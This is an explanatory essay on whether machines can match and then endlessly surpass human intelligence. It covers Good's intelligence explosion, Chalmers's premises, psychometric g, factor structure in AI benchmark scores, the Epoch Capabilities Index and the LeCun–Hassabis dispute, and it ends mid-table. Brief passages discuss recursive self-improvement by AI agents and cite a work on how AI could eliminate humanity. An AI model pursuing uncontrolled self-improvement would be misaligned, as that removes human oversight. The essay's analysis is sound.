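# Whether Human Intelligence Can Be Reproduced in Machines and Grow Without Limit

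## The claim and the five assumptions inside it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, translating or writing programs. Since the 1960s, some researchers in the field and many people outside it have argued that machines will one day match human intelligence, surpass it, and then keep improving themselves, perhaps forever. Critics have attacked nearly every part of that claim. The debate is hard to follow, partly because the two sides are often arguing about different parts of the claim.

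### Good's argument

Most versions of the claim go back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument relies only on the machine's superior ability to design machines, although his definition covers every intellectual activity.

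Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had described the route in more everyday terms. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

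### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that a critic has to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" in a narrow sense, for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

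1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers's rough timetable has AI arriving within centuries and each later step within decades. He also excludes "defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which lets him leave open whether the machine is conscious or understands anything.

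Chalmers argues for equivalence from the possibility of simulating a brain and the fact that unthinking evolution produced human intelligence. He bases amplification on Good's reasoning and the assumption that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Extension depends on how the first human-level machine is made. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes, may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a person is no cleverer than the person. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

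The timetable was deliberately cautious. Chalmers lists predictions by Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000; the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030; and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a singularity (here another name for the intelligence explosion) by 2021 but later dropped that prediction. Chalmers himself put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

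In the *Introduction* to two journal issues of replies, Awret (2012) sorted Chalmers's critics by what they reject. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejected equivalence, arguing that the brain does not compute. The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued against each of Chalmers's methods of extension. Igor Aleksander, also an AI researcher, held that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design. The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises but put more weight on long-run economic trends than on Good's feedback loop.

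### Kelly's list

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology and a founding editor of *Wired*, came at the claim from the other side. In 2017 he published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on The Technium, his website. The essay lists what people have to believe if they fear that a superhuman AI will soon take over:

- AI is already becoming smarter than people, and exponentially so.
- Engineers will give it a general-purpose intelligence like the human one.
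- They can make human intelligence in silicon.
- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- An exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

Kelly found no evidence for any of these assumptions and disputed each one. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing, and that human minds are not general-purpose and artificial ones will not be either. He also argued that cost will limit attempts to emulate human thought in other materials, that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Learning how cells age, for example, takes experiments as well as thought.

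This list would be an unfair summary of Chalmers, whose argument doesn't assume exponential growth or the absence of limits. It does assume what Kelly attacks first, that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and Chalmers admits that "AI+" makes no sense otherwise. Kelly's item about solving humanity's problems concerns what a superintelligence would be good for, not whether one is possible.

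### The five assumptions

Put together, the believers' argument and the critic's list yield five assumptions.

1. Intelligence is one quantity, so that one can rank any two minds, human or artificial, by how much of it they have.
2. A machine can reproduce the human kind of intelligence.
3. A machine can exceed the human level, which in practice means that people can build the first machine that does.
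4. A machine above the human level can raise itself, by changing itself or by building a better successor that does the same in turn.
5. Once above the human level, machine intelligence meets no limit as it grows.

The process by which a machine raises itself is usually called recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how this process can run through a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The process does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. The assumptions about self-improvement and about limits are also conditional. They concern what would happen if a machine above the human level existed, and they could be true even if nobody ever built one.

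No assumption in the list follows from the other four. For example, even if intelligence is not a single quantity by which all minds can be ranked, a machine might still have every human ability, then surpass people at programming and write a better programmer than itself, which writes a better one, and so on without end. Chalmers works this case out formally. He needs only a capacity that feeds back on itself, such as programming, and another capacity people care about that rises with it.

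Or suppose that machines never reproduce the human kind of intelligence, because silicon hardware always gives rise to a different way of thinking. They could outrank people all the same. Kelly himself points out that the aeroplane, with its propellers and rigid wings, flies in a way unknown in nature. (This case works only if "reproduce" means having intelligence in the way people have it. If it means matching human results, a machine that beats people at everything has already matched them.)

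Machines might also reach the human level but fail to exceed it. Engineers could emulate a brain, for example, and get a machine exactly as intelligent as the original, but find no way to make a more intelligent one. Intelligence may have no upper limit, and a machine already above the human level might be able to keep improving, but nobody can build that machine. Chalmers calls this a failure of takeoff.

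Machines might also become more intelligent than people but be unable to improve themselves, if higher intelligence did not make them better designers. Human researchers would then have to improve them, and could in principle do so for ever. Finally, machines might satisfy the first four assumptions and far exceed any human, but then stop improving because energy is finite.

Even without a physical limit, growth in intelligence can be limited if the gains shrink fast enough. Chalmers considers an endless series of machines in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but the total gain never reaches 22 per cent.

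### Exceeding, exploding and having no limit

People often conflate the claims that machines will exceed human intelligence, that they will do so suddenly, and that they will improve forever. The first claim is about the level machines reach, and reaching it could take a century of ordinary engineering.

The word "explosion" refers to speed. Good explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever occurred in a science. Recent usage is close to his. In September 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which describes an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases where intelligence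 explodes, but also for cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple or the gains soon fizzle out.

Growth without limit is also different from an intelligence explosion. A quantity that gains one point every century grows without limit but never explodes, and an explosion can stop at a ceiling. Muehlhauser (2012) replied to McDermott that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Chalmers's formal argument yields arbitrarily high values of a capacity if it feeds back on itself forever, but he adds that the feedback need only last long enough to reach superintelligence. If that requires a hundredfold increase and each generation adds 10 per cent, forty-nine generations are enough.

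The literal "for ever" has a clearer source in an argument about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Yudkowsky condensed in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that human-level AI systems take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and the intervals add up as

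2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. Chalmers, who recounts the argument, replies that current physics rules out such an unending series, though he thinks human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits.

In 1962, Good considered the possibility that machines would never reach human genius and would be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating, and composing uninspired music and verse. He thought this unlikely, but that leaves open whether there is a limit far above human genius. So neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's needs the assumption that intelligence has no limit, and refuting that assumption alone would not refute either argument.

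### Terms from computing, and the systems of 2026

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. He showed that a single such machine can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of the other machine. Nobody has found a step-by-step calculation that a Turing machine cannot do, and most computer scientists think there is none. Many people therefore expect that if what a brain does is computation, a computer could do it too. Kelly objects that this equivalence between machines assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has.

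A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes a result on to other units. Engineers train the network by repeatedly making small changes to the weights to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that prediction was better than his predictions about dates. A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools such as a web browser.

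Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human ability. Definitions differ, and Chalmers's "AI" is among the less demanding. The most common definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. That is a lower bar than Chalmers's comparison with the mouse. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. It no longer separates the best systems once they all get nearly everything right.

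By autumn 2026, AI systems were doing a measurable share of the research used to develop their successors. GovAI cites self-reports from two companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that in August AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a rising share of the work is not yet a self-sustaining process. AI systems have difficulty with long and complex tasks, so it is uncertain whether they could sustain such a process with little human direction. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided over whether self-sustaining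 improvement is possible and when it might come, and that many reject the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether.

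## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

For more than a century, psychologists have measured a pattern in how people's test scores differ, and they call it general intelligence. The pattern is real, and AI systems show it too, but it is much weaker evidence that intelligence is a single quantity than the name suggests.

### The general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others. Spearman (1904) concluded in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* that all the tests had something in common, now called the general factor, or g. Later researchers found the same pattern. Krakauer (2026) reviews the evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and describes the pattern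 as robust across test batteries, populations and cultures.

Spearman's method, factor analysis, starts from correlations. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities that could produce the observed correlations. In the simplest version, each person has one value of g, and each test score is that value times the test's "loading", plus a part specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings.

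Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.9, an arithmetic test 0.8 and a puzzle test 0.7. The correlations are:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- vocabulary and puzzles: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- arithmetic and puzzles: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

A psychologist sees only the correlations and has to work backwards from them to the loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third gives 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, the square of vocabulary's loading of 0.9. A test's squared loading is also the share of the differences in its scores (the variance) that g accounts for. For the three tests, the shares are 81, 64 and 49 per cent, so g accounts for about 65 per cent of the variance overall.

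This fit is no evidence for g, however, because with three tests, three loadings can be chosen to match any three positive correlations, unless one loading comes out above 1, which is impossible. With four tests there are six correlations but only four loadings, so the theory can fail. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.6, it must correlate with the others at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. With ten tests, ten loadings have to reproduce forty-five correlations, which is why serious studies use many tests.

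A single factor never fits real test batteries perfectly, because similar tests correlate more than g alone would predict. In his 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies, John Carroll therefore arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. According to Krakauer, a single dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores.

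### Four explanations of one table

Spearman regarded g as more than a statistic and linked it to "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. Others have identified it with the speed of mental processing or with a particular network in the brain. On all these views, g is a single cause that makes people better or worse at all mental tasks.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a common cause. Imagine that the mind has 1,000 small independent elements, or "bonds", and that people differ at random in which of them work well. Each test draws on a random selection: 810 for vocabulary, 640 for arithmetic and 490 for puzzles. Vocabulary and arithmetic will then share about 518 bonds by chance. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals:

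518 ÷ √(810 × 640) = 0.72.

The other two pairs correlate at 0.63 and 0.56, as in the previous example, and a fourth random selection of bonds would also fit the pattern. A psychologist would extract a g with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. This g would correspond to the number of good bonds a person has, but that number doesn't make any of the bonds good.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more from an arithmetic book, for example, and practice with arithmetic may help with puzzles. In a simple model with two abilities, the final level of each is its own starting contribution plus half the final level of the other. If the starting contributions are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 0.8. With three abilities, one can choose amounts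 of help that produce correlations of exactly 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's account. Every test needs several mental processes. Some are specific to words or shapes, while others, such as controlling attention and holding things in mind, are needed for nearly all tests. Someone with poor attention will fail many kinds of question, even with an excellent vocabulary. The more processes two tests share, the more strongly they correlate, so suitable amounts of overlap produce the same three numbers.

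Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap all accept a form of psychometric g but deny psychological g. No analysis of a single table of correlations can show which explanation is right, but other evidence might. For instance, teaching children vocabulary should in time improve their arithmetic if mutualism is right, but not if g is a single cause that the teaching leaves unchanged.

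If a single cause lies behind all of intelligence, engineers could perhaps find it and increase it in machines. If Thomson was right, no such cause exists, and they would have to improve a great many bonds instead.

### Gould's objection and what survives of it

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused its defenders of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. Factor analysis summarises correlations by drawing axes through them, and there is more than one valid way to draw the axes. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone had put his through clusters of similar tests and found several separate abilities and no g. Gould argued that since the descriptions with and without g fit the data equally well, the data can't show that g is an object in the head.

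Psychometricians replied that g is harder to eliminate. Thurstone's separate abilities correlate with each other, so a factor analysis of those abilities produces g again. g also doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. Krakauer cites research in which independently constructed batteries yielded general factors that correlated above 0.95, and other work in which g predicted education, job performance and health. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of g, described it as a "distillate" of performance and so was hardly claiming to have found an object, though he also tried to explain it by processing speed.

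This seems a good defence of g as a measurement. It doesn't answer Gould's main point, because a summary can also be stable and useful. In Thomson's model, for example, any large battery of tests would give much the same count of good bonds, and that count would predict exam results well.

### What g and IQ leave out

Even if g had a single cause, it would still describe differences between people. An ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to g, even if it takes a lot of intelligence. If all people had identical minds, there would be no g, however intelligent they were.

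Researchers have also reported a general factor in mice, but it only compares mice with other mice. Subtracting it from the human factor would not show how far a person's intelligence is above a mouse's. Chalmers defined superintelligence in terms of that distance, so he needs another way to measure it.

Another problem with IQ is that it is a ranking expressed as a number. Test makers give the test to a representative sample, rank the scores, and assign numbers so that the average is 100 and the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 115 therefore means doing better than about 84 per cent of people, and 130 means doing better than about 98 per cent. No point on the scale represents zero intelligence, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with 70, and "a thousand times more intelligent" has no meaning. The ranking also runs out of people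 at high scores. An IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, which is roughly nine times the world's population.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, points out that going from an IQ of 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The two steps are equal on the IQ scale because the scores are defined to fit a bell curve.

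### The common factor in AI scores

AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which there would be no reason to expect if g depended on something peculiar to the human brain. Ilić and Gignac gave an early demonstration in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), treating 591 language models as test-takers and 12 benchmarks as the tests. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50 per cent they gave as typical for people, though the benchmarks were rather alike, which probably inflated the figure. They preferred to call the factor "artificial general achievement" rather than artificial general intelligence, because the scores looked more like acquired knowledge than fresh reasoning and because they thought true AGI should show itself on spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

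Those models are now old, but later studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer got 90 per cent from 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. His figure isn't strictly comparable, because he used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, including some that is specific to each test. In the three-test example above, where g accounts for 65 per cent of the variance, the first principal component captures 76 per cent.

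The number of factors is less certain than these percentages suggest. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), where Ilić found one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test batteries that don't cover enough kinds of ability. If every test in a battery measures nearly the same thing, the battery will yield one factor whatever the test-takers are like.

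Differences in release date inflate the factor too. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models have had more computing power and better training than older ones, and beat them at almost everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warned that the range of release dates substantially affects such figures.

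Krakauer tried to remove this effect by measuring how far each model stood above or below the trend for its release date. The first component then accounted for 77 per cent of the variance instead of 90, so the trend explains some of the common factor, but far from all of it. A straight-line correction for date can't remove every shared influence, because two models from the same month can differ enormously in size, and a bigger model is usually better at most things.

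Krakauer also tests whether the factor has weakened since companies began to release models specialised in reasoning. The first component captured 64 per cent of the variance on four benchmarks among models from September 2024 onwards, down from 92 per cent in the period to March 2024. But the later figure comes from four models, and he says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

His other evidence for specialisation is mixed. After removing the common factor from the five-benchmark data, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. This is largely a product of the method, because subtracting what five roughly equal scores have in common leaves remainders that must sum to about zero, and five such remainders with equal variance correlate at −0.25 on average. The clusters are more informative. Competition mathematics still clustered with advanced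 science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests that models have distinct strengths beyond the common factor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The strong correlations allow researchers to put AI models on one scale, even when the models are years apart and have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count of June 2026. Each model has one number for its capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

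score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, one at 160 about 73 per cent, one at 170 about 88 per cent and one at 180 about 95 per cent. Near the top, a large gain in capability makes little difference to the score, so harder benchmarks are needed to measure further gains. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, relying on models that have taken several of the same tests. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a capability estimate.

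Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method so that it could estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, it gave Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

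The index is better than IQ for following AI progress because it doesn't depend on anyone's rank in a population. But it still can't give a meaning to "a thousand times more intelligent". Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, with ten points meant to be equally impressive anywhere on it. That holds only because the formula subtracts difficulty from capability. One could instead give each model the number e^(ECI ÷ 10) and rewrite the formula to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but GPT-5 would be 7.4 times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 20 points above it. Using e^(ECI ÷ 5) would make it 55 times as capable. The benchmark results fit all these versions equally well, so they can't show how many times more capable one model is than another.

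The single number also hides reversals. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared Astra with Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1, using versions of the index restricted to one field. (Epoch AI then had Astra at 166 overall.)

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. These gaps are small, and the overall ranking is reasonable for someone who cares about the average of many tasks. A company that wants a model for programming would rank the two in the opposite order.

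### One ability or shared training

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that could explain why one dimension captures so much of the data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities that each take separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers work on all of them. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds.

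Spearman and Thomson disagreed about whether the general factor in human test scores reflects a single underlying ability, and the same question arises for AI models. Nobody designed the population of human minds, but AI companies choose what to train their models on and can see which benchmarks the public watches. A general factor in the models' scores could therefore result from the companies' decisions, even if no single ability inside the models corresponds to it.

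Past AI systems provide evidence for both views. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, but they outdid specialised programs at a range of language tasks. That looks like one ability, or at least like training that carries over from one task to another.

The "Claudiness" of the title is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured about half the variance. A second component, only borderline significant, distinguished models that were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these models were versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on this kind of programming, and excelling at it evidently did not make the models excel at mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and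 puts more weight on the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data. Even that spending is inconclusive, because specialised training might turn out to improve unrelated skills.

A direct test would be to give the models a task quite unlike anything in their training data and check whether their scores still followed the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what the training data contain.

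### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single scale to look for. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But there are enormously many of both, and no privileged way to sort them into types or decide how much each type counts. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, just as plausible, would give something very different. (Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which weights environments by their simplicity, is an attempt to supply such a formula.)

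They also deny that the human level is a natural mark on the scale. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A test of what people happen to be good at will put them near the top. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but no one proposes using them as the standard.

AI is likely to be what they call "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to odd errors. They argue that a model's high IQ test score is weak evidence of its other abilities, because the link between such puzzles and wider competence was found in humans. They also argue that a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make image-recognition programs misidentify it, but people fall for optical illusions too,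 and we don't take that as evidence that they lack intelligence.

How much this matters for the larger claim depends on how strongly the dimensions correlate. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say, a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the dimensions correlate weakly. Among AI models on current benchmarks, they correlate strongly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that benchmarks cover a tiny and unrepresentative part of what a mind might do, and that a correlation among AI models doesn't show how to compare a model with a person. Both points seem right to the extent that the benchmarks leave out things people care about, such as handling objects.

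But a believer in superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. Suppose one system scores 60 in mathematics and 40 in persuasion, and another scores 40 and 60. Which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability gets, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say. A third system that scores 90 and 80 beats both whatever the weights are. Similarly, if several abilities rise together, a machine can end up ahead of people at each one, without anyone having to combine them into a single score. Bostrom defines superintelligence in this way, domain by domain.

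Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that as long as AI is built differently from people, people will keep some advantages, and they consider a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities much more likely than a general superintelligence. This prediction about which abilities will improve could be wrong even if their argument against a single scale of intelligence is right. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to training models on everything, even in the contingent world. But in that world, developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, and a machine that made itself a brilliant programmer would still need training in other skills.

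## Whether human intelligence is general or specialised

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his research on neural networks, thinks people are wrong to use themselves as the usual example of general intelligence. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer. He repeated the point more rudely on a podcast in December, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that he was "just plain incorrect". Their dispute is partly about terminology and partly about how much a finite mind can learn. The second question matters to anyone who hopes to give a machine general intelligence by copying human intelligence.

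### Chess and blind spots

LeCun's favourite evidence that human intelligence is specialised is chess. People "suck" at it, he said on the podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. To choose a move by search, a player has to work through a tree of moves and replies. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, looking two moves ahead for each side means considering 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play, which computers have the memory for but people don't. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he adds that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. He also says that mathematicians once made a career of filling in logarithm tables, which computers now do far better.

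In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors published a fuller version of this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many unlike things, such as planning a journey, walking over rough ground and recognising a face. The other is that a person can train for almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular because humans, shaped by natural selection to survive in the physical world, defined "general" as whatever they themselves can do or learn.

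Goldfeder and colleagues support this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while chess is much easier for computers than for people. So the tasks people find hard are not necessarily hard in themselves. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, shows how far a person can adapt to chess, yet programmers can fairly easily write a program that plays far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and argue that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

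The chess example seems to me to show only a limit on how well people play, and a bad player still plays chess. Nothing our ancestors did to survive was much like chess, yet a child can learn the rules in an afternoon, and no dog can learn to play even badly. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention as something animals do and people can't do well, is similar. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though far less precisely than bats. People can learn both skills, but only to a low level.

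Blind spots are harder to assess, since nobody can list the problems that people are unable to notice. But people have found some of their blind spots. Physicists discovered radio waves, which no human sense detects, and engineers built receivers for them. Statisticians can describe the task of finding a pattern among thousands of variables, although they need a computer to do it. These examples count against the view that people can never perceive what they lack, but they are little help in estimating how much people still haven't noticed.

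### Tooby's iron law

John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, had reached a similar view by studying how the mind evolved. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) describes the mind as a bundle of "idiot savants", specialised programs, each brilliant in one domain, such as spatial relations, contagion or emotional expressions, and useless elsewhere. His law holds that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He infers that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that producing it would require adding different kinds of program, not just more neurons or transistors.

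Combining the programs is itself a hard problem. The brain has to work out which program to use for which problem, translate between their different forms of data, and settle conflicts between them. Tooby once got halfway up a cliff and found that his terror of falling interfered with his need to climb to safety. Natural selection solved such problems well enough for people to leave descendants. It never had to produce a mind that could solve every possible problem, so it has produced only a tiny and peculiar subset of the possible programs. Tooby thinks engineers could build a limitless number of others, some of which would detect relationships in the world that no person has noticed.

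This is too strong as a law. Learning to read makes a child better at learning arithmetic from a book, not worse. Large language models, which did not exist when Tooby wrote, are also hard to reconcile with his view, because one training method gives them skill at translation, programming and mathematics. A trained model may still contain many specialised parts, in which case he was right about the structure of a capable mind but wrong about how engineers would have to make one. His point about the unexplored programs doesn't depend on the law, only on evolution having had limited time and a limited purpose, which nobody disputes.

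### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis objected on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean doing well in every computable environment. As The Decoder reports, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. By "general" he means that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) as approximate Turing machines, and therefore general in this sense. On the chess example, he argued that Carlsen may not play perfectly with finite memory and limited time, but that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

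The comparison with a Turing machine is weaker evidence that human intelligence is general than it seems. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any finite list of instructions, but so can a laptop with enough memory, even one that has never learned anything. Carrying out a procedure is also different from discovering it. And a system with unlimited data and memory can "learn" any finite task by storing the answer to every possible question, which takes no intelligence.

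The inventions are better evidence that human intelligence is general. Natural selection never favoured a talent for aerodynamics, so the ability to design an aircraft must have come from abilities that evolved for something else and turned out to be very widely applicable. One might object that it took thousands of engineers, drawing on several centuries of written physics, to design the 747. That makes the individual brain look less general and a literate society more so, but the society is still made of human brains.

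Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused the two terms, and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Arithmetic supports the view that human intelligence is specialised. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a patient has a disease from sixty yes/no symptoms. There are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of symptoms, over a billion billion, and a diagnostic rule assigns yes or no to each. Most such rules have no pattern, so the doctor could learn one only by memorising the answer for every combination. A human brain has at most about a million billion connections between its cells, far too few to store that many answers.

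But this argument also applies to machines. With three hundred symptoms, the list would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms, so no computer could store it. If "general" means being able to handle most possible rules, nothing physical can be general. LeCun would agree, since he told Manyika that his objection was to the word "general". Hassabis could reply that no doctor has ever needed a rule without a pattern.

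### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's side cites the no-free-lunch theorem to show that no intelligence can be general. A small example contains most of the proof. Suppose you want to know which of three shops are open on a public holiday, and you know only that the first is open. The other two can be open or closed in four combinations. The table gives the number of correct guesses for three ways of guessing.

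| True state of the other two | Guess: both open | Guess: open, closed | Guess: both closed |
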